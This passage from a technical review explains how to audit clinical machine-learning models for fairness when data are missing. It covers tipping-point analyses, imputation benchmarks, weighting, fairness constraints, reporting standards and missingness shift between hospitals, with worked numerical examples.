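The plot cannot separate the effect of a missing value from other differences between patients with and without that value. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that uses ambulance records to sort German emergency patients into four levels of urgency. It recognised 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but only four of the six (67%) without a recorded age. Patients without a recorded age were also much more likely to be in the most urgent category (6.6% against 1.4%), perhaps because the ambulance crew had no time to ask. Deleting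 recorded ages and rerunning the model would show how much of the difference comes from the missing age itself.

### Shifting the imputed values

The fourth test deals with data missing not at random (MNAR). Most imputation methods assume that data are missing at random (MAR), which the auditor cannot confirm from the recorded data. A tipping-point analysis measures how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the auditor's conclusion. The auditor adds a number *δ* to every imputed value in one group, recalculates the gap, and increases *δ* until the conclusion changes.

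In this invented example, a hospital flags patients whose predicted risk of death is above a fixed threshold. Of the 40 women in the test set who died, 20 had a measured lactate and 20 had an imputed one. The model missed 4 deaths in the measured group and 12 in the imputed group. The false negative rate for men is 25%, and the auditor has decided in advance that a gap of more than 5 percentage points between men and women requires action.

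| *δ* (mmol/L) | Deaths missed among 20 untested women | FNR, women | Gap, women minus men | False alarms among 400 untested women who survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 40% | +15 points | 40 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 35% | +10 points | 52 |
| 1.0 | 7 | 27.5% | +2.5 points | 70 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 22.5% | −2.5 points | 92 |

The conclusion changes when *δ*, the amount added to the women's imputed lactate values, is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0. Clinicians can judge whether untested women could plausibly have had lactate that much higher than comparable tested women. This is plausible if the women went untested because the laboratory had closed for the night and the hospital sent only the men's samples elsewhere. If clinicians skipped the test because the women looked well, *δ* should be negative, and correcting the imputed values would widen the gap.

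Almost any upward shift lowers the FNR, because it makes every untested woman look sicker. The last column of the table shows the drawback. The auditor should therefore check calibration at each *δ* and be suspicious of a shift that closes the gap but raises the women's predicted risks well above their actual death rate.

Whether to retrain the model after each shift depends on what the analysis is meant to measure. Keeping the trained model fixed measures how sensitive its predictions are to the imputed values. Retraining shows what a different pipeline would have produced, but a network that receives both the mask and the patient's sex can learn to subtract *δ*. The gap would then barely change at any *δ*, even if the imputed values were wrong.

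### How much a small group can show

The number of patients with the outcome limits all of these tests. For an FNR based on *n* deaths, an approximate 95% interval is

FNR ± 1.96 × √(FNR × (1 − FNR) / *n*).

With 40 deaths and an FNR of 30%, the margin of error is 14 percentage points either way, giving an interval of 16% to 44%. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many deaths. The formula fails for very small groups. If a model misses none of 10 deaths, the formula gives an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval, which works better for small numbers, runs from 0% to 28%. Calibration is no easier to measure, since chance alone can change a count of 40 deaths by about 12 in either direction.

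Roller and colleagues, for example, tested a deep network that predicted deaths in MIMIC-III from vital signs and notes. The test set had 3,099 patients, including 270 Black patients, of whom 24 died. The AUPRC was 0.44 for Black patients (95% interval 0.23 to 0.63) and 0.62 for White patients (0.56 to 0.67). To compare the groups, the researchers drew 1,000 bootstrap samples (random samples of the test patients with replacement) and counted how often the difference disappeared or reversed.

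The model's performance did not differ significantly between men and women, Hispanic and White patients, or White and Asian patients. It was significantly better for White than for Black patients, but the test was one-sided, so it could detect a difference only in that direction. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.10, so the difference is suggestive but not firmly established.

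Comparing two pipelines is more precise than measuring a gap between patient groups, because both pipelines make predictions for the same patients. For example, pipeline A might fail to predict 12 of the 40 deaths in a group (30%), while pipeline B fails to predict 20 of the same 40 (50%).

| | B flags | B misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flags | 19 | 9 |
| A misses | 1 | 11 |

Both pipelines were tested on the same 40 patients. They agree on 30, who contribute nothing to the 20-point difference between the two rates. Of the other 10, 9 favour A. If the pipelines were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time (McNemar's exact test). The margin of error for the paired difference is 14 points. If the rates had come from separate sets of 40 patients, it would be 21 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

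To test whether the gap differs between the two pipelines, the auditor can draw bootstrap samples of the test patients, calculate the gap under both pipelines in each sample and subtract one from the other. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the change is unlikely to be due only to which patients happened to be in the test set.

A different random start can also change a network's predictions, and bootstrapping the test patients does not capture this. The auditor should train each pipeline several times and check that the difference between pipelines exceeds the difference between runs of the same pipeline. Arif Khan and colleagues use a related measure called label stability. They train 50 models, each on a random 80% of the training data, and count how many classify a patient as positive (*B*₊) and how many as negative (*B*₋). The patient's stability is |*B*₊ − *B*₋|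 / 50, so if 40 models classify a patient as positive and 10 as negative, the stability is 0.6. They average stability over the whole test set, but an auditor could average it by group to see whose predictions are least stable.

Making many comparisons produces false alarms, as it does with tests on the mask. An audit of 12 pipelines, 6 groups and 3 measures involves 216 tests, so we would expect about 11 false alarms at the 5% level. These would tend to cluster because all the pipelines share the same patients.

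Selecting the pipeline with the smallest observed gap creates a similar problem. If 12 pipelines had the same true gap and independent errors, the lowest estimate would on average be 1.6 standard errors too low. Testing the pipelines on the same patients reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The auditor should name the main comparisons in advance, choose the pipeline using validation patients, and use the test patients only to confirm the result.

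### Other explanations for a gap

A model may do worse for a small group simply because it was trained on few patients from that group. The auditor can check this by cutting the majority's training data to the size of the minority's and retraining. If the majority's performance then falls to the minority's level, sample size could account for the gap. Sample size did not fully explain the gap in the data used by Roller and colleagues, since the model did worse for Black patients (9% of the total) than for Asian (2%) or Hispanic (3%) patients, though this ranking is uncertain because there were so few deaths.

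Differences in how common the outcome is can produce a gap in some measures even when the model makes errors at identical rates. Precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, is

precision = *TPR·π* / (*TPR·π* + *FPR·*(1 − *π*)),

where *TPR* is the true positive rate (1 − FNR), *FPR* is the false positive rate and *π* is the share of patients with the outcome. In the test data of Roller and colleagues, 8.9% of Black patients and 11.4% of White patients died. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10% in both groups, precision would be 41% for Black patients and 47% for White patients. Part of the reported difference in AUPRC may have arisen this way. The gap in AUC, which does not depend directly on the death rate, was only 0.03. An auditor can correct precision by using the same *π* for every group.

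Biased labels are harder to deal with. Labels for many outcomes, such as organ failure, depend on test results, so an untested patient may be labelled healthy. In the next example, 100 patients in each group have circulatory failure, but only those who were tested are labelled as having it. The model misses 20% of tested cases and 60% of untested ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
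| Cases in the record (tested) | 90 | 60 |
| Cases missing from the record (untested) | 10 | 40 |
| Recorded cases the model misses | 18 | 12 |
| Unrecorded cases the model misses | 6 | 24 |
| FNR according to the record | 20% | 20% |
| True FNR | 24% | 36% |

The audit would find no gap, although the true gap is 12 points. It would also count as false alarms the 16 untested patients in group B whom the model correctly flagged, compared with 4 in group A. Changing the imputation cannot expose the problem, because every pipeline uses the same labels. The auditor can instead repeat the analysis with an outcome that does not depend on testing, such as death, or ask clinicians to review the notes of a random sample of patients labelled healthy from each group. When Roller and colleagues checked their emergency data by hand, they found that about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong.

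Preprocessing can also alter the labels. If the developer derives the outcome from carried-forward lactate values, changing the imputation method changes who counts as ill, and the pipelines are no longer comparable. The developer should calculate the labels once, from the raw data.

Finally, leaving patients with incomplete records out of the evaluation can hide a gap. Suppose 200 majority and 40 minority patients in a test set died. Among those with complete records, the model missed 30 of 150 majority deaths and 3 of 15 minority deaths, a false negative rate of 20% in both groups. Among those with incomplete records, it missed 20 of 50 majority deaths and 11 of 25 minority deaths. Across all patients, the false negative rates are 25% for the majority and 35% for the minority, so evaluating only complete cases would hide a gap of 10 percentage points.

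### FAMEWS, an audit tool for early-warning models

Some of these checks exist as open software. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, in *FAMEWS* (2024), describe a tool for auditing models that repeatedly estimate whether an intensive care patient will deteriorate in the next few hours. They built it around a model of circulatory failure for HiRID, a Swiss intensive care dataset, and also tested it on MIMIC-III and on recurrent networks. At a minimum, the user supplies predictions and true labels for each time step. The tool produces a PDF report that compares each group of patients with everyone else in five respects:

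- performance, including corrections of precision and AUPRC for how common the outcome is
- how long before an event the first correct alarm comes
- the typical values of medical variables, especially those that define the outcome
- which inputs influence the predictions most
- missing measurements and their relation to performance

The comparison of medical variables is meant to detect biased labels. If patients labelled healthy in one group have unusually high lactate, for example, the outcome definition may be missing cases in that group. The comparison can only use recorded values, so it would overlook patients with no lactate test.

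For missingness, the user supplies the data before imputation and states how often clinicians normally measure each variable. FAMEWS treats a reading as valid for that interval and calculates the measurement intensity

*I* = 1 − *N*ₘ / *N*ₑ,

where *N*ₑ is the number of measurements expected during the stay and *N*ₘ the number missed. If clinicians normally measure lactate every 4 hours, a 48-hour stay has 12 expected measurements. A patient without a valid reading for 12 of those hours has missed 3, so *I* is 0.75. The example report classes anything below 0.9 as insufficient and puts patients with no measurement in a separate category. A chi-squared test then checks whether these categories are related to the patient groups.

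The tool next compares the model's performance at time points with a valid reading, at those where the last reading is too old, and in patients with no reading. This is close to the third test above, but for one variable at a time. FAMEWS does not retrain the model with another imputation or vary the imputed values, so it can show that missing measurements and poor performance occur together but not that imputation is the cause. Its performance comparison by missingness also pools all patient groups, so the user would have to run that part separately for each group to find out whether a missing lactate lowers performance more in one than in another. A developer who runs the whole tool once for each candidate pipeline can use the reports for the first test, and Hoche and colleagues intend the tool for comparing design choices of this kind.

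FAMEWS's markers of statistical significance need caution. It draws 100 bootstrap samples, calculates a measure for the group and for everyone else in each, and compares the two sets of 100 values with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set tends to be higher. The test requires independent observations, but the bootstrap samples all come from the same patients. Treating the 100 values as independent makes the standard error about a tenth of its proper size. A gap of 5 points with a true standard error of 7.7 points is well within chance, but it would appear to be 6.5 standard errors from zero.

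By this reasoning, the tool would mark a group with no real disadvantage as significantly worse about 40% of the time. FAMEWS applies a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, but this barely helps because the *p*-values are already far too small. The sizes of the differences in the report are still useful. To estimate their uncertainty, the auditor should calculate the gap within each of at least 1,000 bootstrap samples and take the middle 95% of the results.

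### What benchmarks of imputation and fairness have found

Benchmarks can start from complete data, so researchers know what the gap between patient groups would have been with nothing missing. According to *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025), comprehensive benchmarks of imputation are relatively scarce, and most focus on one type of data or problem. Benchmarks that measure fairness are even rarer.

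The main exception is *Still More Shades of Null*, which tests 15 ways of handling missing values across 7 datasets and 6 types of model, including two neural networks. Arif Khan and colleagues deleted 30% of values under MCAR, MAR and MNAR rules, and under a mixture of the three. They designed the rules to resemble social disadvantage. In the diabetes data, for instance, the MAR rule removed answers about family history for 20% of women and 10% of men.

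In most cases, the difference in true positive rate between disadvantaged and other people stayed close to that of a model trained on the complete data. This held for small and large differences and for every type of missingness. Unfairness was only slightly greater under MAR and MNAR than under MCAR. The exception was BoostClean, which selects how to repair the data while it trains the predictor. The table gives approximate differences in true positive rate, where a negative number means the model misses a larger share of the disadvantaged group's positive cases.

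| Dataset | Complete data | BoostClean after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | −0.10 | 0 |
| Bank marketing | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Law school | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Heart disease | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Reducing the difference in imputation error between groups did not make the model fairer. In the diabetes data, filling in missing categorical values with a dummy value recovered almost none of the true values, while the best methods recovered nearly all of them, yet the resulting models predicted about equally well. An auditor therefore cannot use each group's imputation error as a substitute for comparing predictions between groups.

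These findings seem to conflict with the MIMIC-III results of Jeanselme and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. The reversal in MIMIC-III came from switching between the population mean and the group mean, and none of the 15 methods in the benchmark fills gaps with group means. The benchmark also deleted values only from selected columns, whereas patients in the MIMIC-III study lacked about 40% of their laboratory tests. Chance could also explain the difference, given how few Black patients in that test set died.

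The benchmark's results make an ordinary change of imputer a less likely explanation for a large gap between groups in a simple table with a moderate amount of missing data. They are weaker evidence about deep learning on hospital records, because only two of the datasets are medical, with 952 and 70,000 people, and neither has the long series of repeated measurements on which clinical networks usually train.

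## Reducing a gap and reporting how missing data were handled

If an audit suggests that missing data contribute to a gap between patient groups, the developer can record more values, change the imputation, weight patients, train the model under a fairness constraint or set a separate threshold for each group. It makes sense to try these remedies in that order, because only recording more values adds information about patients, and changing thresholds does not correct the model's errors in ranking patients.

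### Recording more values

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) deleted 10%, 50% or 70% of one group's input values and 10% of the other's, then estimated the highest accuracy any model could reach while performing similarly for both groups. This limit fell as the first group lost more values, because requiring similar performance ties the second group's results to the first's. An existing fairness method also became less effective. The gaps were artificial, but a hospital that relies on an algorithm to make up for tests nobody ordered should expect the same problem.

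A hospital can sometimes fill a gap without more tests by getting the results from another provider, much as Han and colleagues recovered diagnosis codes from a second source. Otherwise it has to remove the cause of the gap, for instance by extending laboratory hours, and wait for data from new patients.

### Changing the imputation

Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, worked out why one imputation can suit two groups unequally. They assume that values are missing completely at random within each group, and that the developer fills every gap with the constant that gives the lowest average squared error. The difference between the groups' reconstruction errors is then

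|(*p*₁ − *p*₀)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)² + *σ*₀² − *σ*₁²|,

where *p* is a group's share of all missing values, *μ* its mean and *σ*² its variance. If the shares differ, the developer can collect more data from the group with more gaps, or resample the training data. If the means differ, imputing each group separately helps, and if the variances differ, the groups may need different imputation methods. None of this is reliable when clinicians test mainly the sickest members of a group.

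Jeong and colleagues also prove that no imputation method is fair for every type of model. For some datasets, no imputation that allows one type of model to be both fair and accurate does the same for another type. This is another reason for developers to compare imputations on their own network.

The best imputation method can also depend on which groups are compared. In the MIMIC-III study by Jeanselme and colleagues, MICE with group membership and missing indicators gave the smallest AUC gap between Black and other patients, but the largest gap by type of insurance.

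Standard imputation usually fails when a dataset stores gaps as unmarked zeros, as with unrecorded diagnoses. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, found that such gaps usually widened differences in how often a model selected each group. They designed imputation and training methods for this case, with some success.

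### Whether to use race or sex in imputation

The main argument for using group membership in imputation is that ignoring it can bias the imputed values. If women have lower haemoglobin than men, a model that ignores sex will tend to impute values that are too high for women. Including group membership can also make the missing at random (MAR) assumption more plausible.

Research on prediction gives some indirect support. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), models that received group membership as an input were well calibrated for each group, both in simulations and when predicting income and insurance coverage from census data. Group membership may still influence a model that doesn't receive it as an input. Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026), in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*,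 describe imaging research in which models could learn group-specific rules if the other inputs revealed the group.

Jeanselme and colleagues showed that group-specific imputation can widen the gap it is meant to reduce. It also conflicts with individual fairness. Using race to define the groups raises further problems, because hospitals often record race badly or not at all, and because differences in recorded values may reflect unequal care. Imputing from those values would extend the inequality to untested patients.

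The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Jeanselme and colleagues object mainly to assuming that group-specific imputation helps. Developers need group membership for the audit anyway, so they can fit the imputation with and without it, and include it only if predictions for the group clearly improve in validation patients. The case for including sex is stronger than the case for including race when a measurement is known to differ biologically between the sexes, as haemoglobin does.

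### Weighting patients by their chance of being observed

Some developers train or evaluate a model only on patients with complete records. Inverse probability weighting corrects for the excluded patients by giving each remaining patient a weight of 1/*π*, where *π* is the estimated probability that a similar patient's record is complete.

In this invented example, a hospital's women's ward has no laboratory service at night, so few women admitted at night have complete records.

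| Patients who died | Number | Complete records | Complete records the model missed | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women, admitted by day | 50 | 40 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Women, admitted at night | 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Men, admitted by day | 50 | 40 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Men, admitted at night | 50 | 40 | 12 | 1.25 |

With weights, the false negative rate (FNR) is (8 × 1.25 + 5 × 5) / 100 = 35% for women and 25% for men, a gap of 10 percentage points. Without weights, the FNR is 13/50 = 26% for women and 20/80 = 25% for men, so the gap appears to be only 1 percentage point.

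The correction makes the estimate less precise. Each of the ten women admitted at night now counts as five, so one more missed death among them would raise the women's FNR by 5 points. The 50 complete records give about as precise an estimate as 32 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 4 would reduce this instability but lower the estimate to 33%.

Zhang and Long (2021) developed the theory behind this correction in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' average prediction errors, and prove an upper limit on how far an estimate from complete records can be from the true difference. One part of the limit reflects how poorly the weighted patients represent the whole population, and is zero if the weights are exactly right. The other part is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of complete records grows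 and is larger when the weights vary more.

The guarantee is loose. With 50,000 simulated people in each group, it showed only that the difference was between 0 and 0.25, when the true value was about 0.13.

Zhang and Long also deleted values from two real datasets. The first was used to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The second was used to predict the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, from the gene activity of 649 people in an Alzheimer's disease study. The table shows the average error in the estimated difference between men and women when values were missing at random.

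| Source of the weights | Reoffending | Alzheimer's study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No weights | 0.0152 | 0.0038 |
| True probabilities | 0.0114 | 0.0037 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0124 | 0.0046 |
| Random forest | 0.0146 | 0.0074 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.0137 | 0.0039 |
| Support vector machine | 0.4650 | 0.0038 |

Most of the estimated weights helped with the reoffending data, but none clearly helped in the Alzheimer's study. Even weights from a logistic regression of the correct form did no better there than leaving the patients unweighted. Zhang and Long suggest that flexible models such as random forests are good at sorting records into complete and incomplete, but this doesn't guarantee that they accurately estimate the probability of a record being complete.

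Developers should therefore check the weights before using them. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinsonian disorders with some missing diagnoses, capped the weights at 20. In *Robust Causal Inference for EHR-based Studies of Point Exposures with Missingness* (2025), a study of weight-loss surgery, the smallest estimated probability was 0.069, equivalent to a weight of about 14. At most 1.8% of patients had a probability of 0.1 or less, so the researchers were not greatly concerned about extreme weights.

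The same weights can multiply each patient's contribution to the training loss. This changes the model itself, whereas Zhang and Long's method only corrects the estimate of its unfairness. But a deep network that fits nearly every training patient may make similar predictions whatever the weights. With 67 laboratory tests, there may be almost no complete records to weight, so weighting is more practical for one or two important variables. Weighting cannot represent a kind of patient whose records are never complete, and if the data are missing not at random (MNAR), the recorded data are not enough to estimate the right weights.

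Another method, reweighing, has a similar name but does not account for missing data. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) gives the weight for group *a* and outcome *y* as P(*a*)P(*y*) / P(*a*, *y*), which removes the association between group and outcome in the training data. Suppose 10% of patients belong to a minority, 10% of all patients die, and minority patients who die make up 2% of all patients. Their weight is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.02 = 0.5, so deaths in the group with the higher death rate would count less in training, which is a poor choice if that group really is sicker.

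### A test on hospital readmissions

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, tested weights together with missing-data indicators for predicting readmission within 30 days, using 101,766 hospital stays of patients with diabetes. The training set had 81,563 stays and the test set had 20,203, with no patient in both. In the test set, 2,254 stays (11.2%) led to readmission.

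The baseline was a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, with missing values replaced by the median or the most common category. The second model added information about which values were missing and weighted patients so that their racial mix matched a target population. Race determined the weights but was not an input to the model. The weights corrected for how well each racial group was represented, but not for a patient's chance of having a complete record.

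| Measure | Better if | Baseline (95% interval) | With indicators and weights (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | Higher | 0.648 (0.637–0.660) | 0.640 (0.628–0.652) |
| Macro F1 | Higher | 0.514 (0.508–0.521) | 0.546 (0.539–0.553) |
| Brier score | Lower | 0.231 (0.230–0.232) | 0.213 (0.212–0.214) |
| Demographic parity difference | Lower | 0.206 (0.147–0.268) | 0.124 (0.101–0.185) |
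| Equalised odds ratio | Closer to 1 | 0.444 (0.222–0.685) | 0.291 (0.097–0.545) |

Macro F1 summarises how well the model classifies patients with and without the outcome, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. The demographic parity difference compares the share of patients the model flags in each racial group. The study defines the equalised odds ratio as the lowest true positive rate of any racial group divided by the highest.

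The second model flagged racial groups at more similar rates but did not detect readmissions more equally. The equalised odds ratio appeared to worsen, but its intervals are so wide that the change could be due to chance.

The better Brier score is also still poor, since giving every patient the average risk of 11.2% would score 0.099, less than half of either model's score. Training gave extra weight to readmissions, which probably inflated the predicted risks. If the second model's risks were lower overall, it would have flagged fewer patients at the fixed threshold of 50%, and that alone could have reduced the demographic parity difference. Comparing the models at thresholds that flagged the same share of patients would have tested this.

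Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An then trained both models on synthetic Medicare claims from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. The test set had 12,801 hospital stays, including 1,232 followed by readmission. The AUC was almost the same (0.798 for the baseline and 0.796 for the second model), but the demographic parity difference rose from 0.693 to 0.730. Synthetic records may not reproduce real relationships between race, missing data and readmission, so this result is weak evidence against the method, but it does not support the fairness gain in the diabetes data. The study did not test the indicators and weights separately or use deep learning.

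### Training under a fairness constraint

A developer can include the gap in what the model learns to minimise:

total loss = prediction loss + *λ* × gap.

A larger *λ* puts more emphasis on equal performance but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A network learns from small batches of patients, so the gap is hard to estimate for a small group. If 6.5% of patients belong to the group and 11.5% of them die, a batch of 256 contains about two deaths in the group.

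Most such methods are designed for complete data, so developers usually impute missing values first. In *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023) prove that imputing first can limit how well a fair model performs, regardless of the size of the training set or the imputation method.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 40 answered "yes" to a question, 40 answered "no" and 20 left it blank. The 80 who answered are healthy, and the 20 who did not are ill. A model that receives the blanks can classify everyone correctly. If the developer fills the blanks with "yes", 20 of the 60 patients with "yes" are ill, and the best the model can do is classify everyone as healthy. This lowers its accuracy from 100% to 80%. Filling the blanks with "no" gives the same result.

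The theorem applies to a variable with a limited set of values, and it shows that such losses can occur, not that they are common. When missing values of a continuous variable such as lactate are filled with a constant, a network can often recognise the filled values, so less information may be lost.

In their simplest solution, Feng and colleagues added indicators for missing values before applying the fairness method. On income and reoffending data, this made little difference when values were missing completely at random or at random, but improved results considerably when they were missing not at random. For non-linear models, they drew repeated samples within each combination of group and outcome, imputed each sample separately, trained a fair model on each and combined the predictions. This often improved fairness and accuracy, though with one fairness method the extra accuracy came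 with a larger gap.

Jeong and colleagues avoid imputation by using decision trees. Training determines whether people with a missing value go left or right at each split, minimising a combination of errors and the gap between groups. On the reoffending data, their trees were more accurate than other fair methods at the same FNR gap. On a survey of high-school students, their trees were more accurate when a larger gap was acceptable, but a competing method reached a smaller gap. The procedure cannot be applied directly to neural networks.

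Neither group of researchers used clinical data. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, also show that many fairness algorithms rely on distributions that may not be recoverable from incomplete training data, so satisfying a fairness constraint in training does not guarantee fairness in practice. Alberola and colleagues report that in MEDFAIR, a medical imaging benchmark, fairness methods did not consistently outperform ordinary training. They warn that a smaller gap can come with lower sensitivity, more false alarms or worse calibration, so the developer should repeat the whole audit after any repair.

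### Setting thresholds by group

The developer can also keep the model and flag patients in one group at a lower predicted risk. Suppose 10 of 100 minority patients die. At a threshold of 20%, the model flags 4 of the 10 and 9 survivors. At 12%, it flags 8 of the 10 and 27 survivors. The false negative rate falls from 60% to 20%, but the number of false alarms triples because lowering the threshold does not make the model better at distinguishing the group's sickest patients from the rest.

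Separate thresholds require the hospital to know each patient's group when it uses the model. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an audit framework tested on synthetic data, stresses that this needs explicit legal, ethical and clinical oversight. It also cautions that thresholds chosen using one set of patients may not work for later patients, and that improving one fairness measure may not improve others. New thresholds are quick to introduce, so they can be a useful temporary measure while the hospital improves its data.

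### What to report

Other researchers can judge these choices only if papers report them. According to the review cited in the first section, few clinical machine learning papers state their assumptions about missing data, and most do not analyse the effect of their choices. Reviews of particular diseases find similar omissions. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, which covers models for use after gestational diabetes, found no report of how much data was missing for 93 of 115 models, and no report of how missing data was handled for 49. *Hypoglycaemia Risk Prediction Models for Type 2 Diabetes* found a description of how missing data was handled for only 17 of 45 models.

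Describing how a study handled missing data does not by itself show whether the method affected some groups more than others. Of 35 public health studies in *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025), 23 described sampling and missing data in reasonable detail, but none considered whether missing values or exclusions affected groups unequally.

Current standards ask for more:

- TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, asks researchers to explain how they handled missing data and why they left any data out. It also asks for the amount of missing data and any differences between key demographic groups.
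- PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for assessing such models, asks reviewers to judge whether the handling of missing data was appropriate.
- STANDING Together, a set of recommendations on health datasets, asks those who compile a dataset to document its limitations, and those who use it to check how these affect different groups.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that makers of AI-enabled medical devices describe how they collected and processed their data and report performance for subgroups. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be representative and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases and gaps in the data. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*The National Law Review*,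 "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

Jeanselme and colleagues recommend that developers investigate why values are missing, state their assumptions, say whether the pattern is likely to change once the model is in use, and report how the fairness results vary with the imputation method. A report on a lactate model might give the observation rate for men and women, split by whether they survived. It could explain that the developer assumed MAR because clinicians follow a written testing protocol, and list the FNR gap under population means, group means and MICE, with confidence intervals.

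If the pattern of missing values will stay the same, the developer can use the listed results to choose an imputation method. If the hospital expects to record more values, the spread of those results shows how uncertain the fairness conclusions are.

Group membership can itself be missing, and the report should show whether this affects the conclusions. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), Anterior, a company that automates decisions on whether an insurer will approve a treatment, calculated its results once with "unknown" as a separate category and once without the people whose group was unknown. The conclusions for sex, age and socioeconomic status were the same in both analyses, but the estimates for race became too imprecise to show whether there was a gap.

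## Using the model in another hospital or a later year

A model that passes every audit at the hospital where it was developed can still fail at another hospital or in a later year, because the tests clinicians order differ between hospitals and change over time. Missingness shift is a change in what gets recorded, and for whom, between training and use. It can happen even when the patients are the same.

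Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, give an example from record-keeping. A healthcare provider's records showed 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although 75.7% to 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or stadium. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in patients' health.

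The amount of missing data also differs between hospitals in different regions. *Domain Adaptation under MNAR Missingness* (Stokes, Do and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 variables between two US regions in the eICU data. On average, nearly 18% of values were missing in the South and about 13% in the Northeast. More than 30 variables had no missing values in the Northeast, compared with fewer than five in the South.

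### The same patients at two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B treat equally ill groups of patients. Clinicians at A measure lactate only in patients who look unwell, while clinicians at B measure it in everyone. A model trained at A has learned only from whether lactate was measured, which at A depends on whether the patient looked unwell.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Actual risk | Predicted risk |
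| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A, lactate measured | 200 | 30 | 15% | 15% |
| Hospital A, lactate not measured | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Hospital B, lactate measured | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 15% |

The model predicts 150 deaths at B, three times the actual number. It also gives every patient at B the same predicted risk, so its AUC there is 0.5, compared with 0.71 at A.

Removing the indicator would not solve the problem, because the lactate values at A come only from patients whom clinicians chose to test. Suppose 120 of the 200 tested patients had normal lactate, but 8 of them (6.7%) died because they were ill in other ways. Of the 80 with high lactate, 22 (27.5%) died. At B, 25 of the 900 patients with normal lactate (2.8%) die, as do 25 of the 100 with high lactate (25%). A model that learned A's risks from lactate values alone would predict about 88 deaths at B instead of the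 actual 50.

Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish two risks that a model might estimate. The missingness-conditional risk, P(*y* | *x*_obs, *m*), uses the observed values and which values are missing. The missingness-unconditional risk, P(*y* | *x*_obs), uses only the observed values. For a tested patient with normal lactate, the conditional risk at A is 6.7% and the unconditional risk is 2.8%. A developer can learn the conditional risk from A's records whatever the reason values are missing, but that risk depends on A's testing habits. The unconditional risk would still be correct at B, but when data are missing not at random (MNAR), A's records may not be enough to learn it.

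### When only one group's testing changes

Suppose hospital A has two sites with 1,000 patients each, and both start with the testing pattern and death rates in the table. Most patients at the second site belong to a minority. The main site then starts measuring lactate in every patient. Staff can follow up the 600 patients with the highest predicted risk, breaking ties at random.

| | Main site, before | Main site, after | Second site, before | Second site, after |
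| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual risk | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average predicted risk | 5% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Patients followed up | 300 | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| False negative rate | 35% | 50% | 35% | 70% |

The false negative rate (FNR) at the second site doubles because its patients lose places to main-site patients whose predicted risks are now too high. Nothing about the second site's patients, their records or their predicted risks has changed, so a calibration check there alone would show no error. The hospital therefore has to compare groups with one another after any change in testing.

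### Telling a change in testing from a change in patients

A hospital may also measure a variable more often because its patients are sicker. In this example, hospitals C and D both measure lactate in 35% of patients, compared with 20% at A, but for different reasons.

| Hospital | Patients with a fast heart rate | Tested, if heart rate is fast | Tested, if heart rate is normal | Tested overall |
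| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| D | 20% | 95% | 20% | 35% |

C has the same testing habits as A but different patients, while D has similar patients but different habits. To tell these cases apart, an auditor can pool two hospitals' records and fit the earlier regression that predicts the mask, with *g* now marking the hospital. If the hospital coefficient stays large after adjusting for complete columns such as age and heart rate, testing habits probably differ. But the coefficient could also be large because C's patients are sicker in ways nobody recorded, so it helps to compare death rates and ask clinicians about their protocols.

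Both changes often occur together. *Multimodal domain adaptation under label shift and blockwise missing modalities* (2026) considers hospitals that lack a whole type of data, such as imaging, and also have a different outcome rate. It argues that a developer cannot correct for the two problems separately.

### Adapting to different gaps

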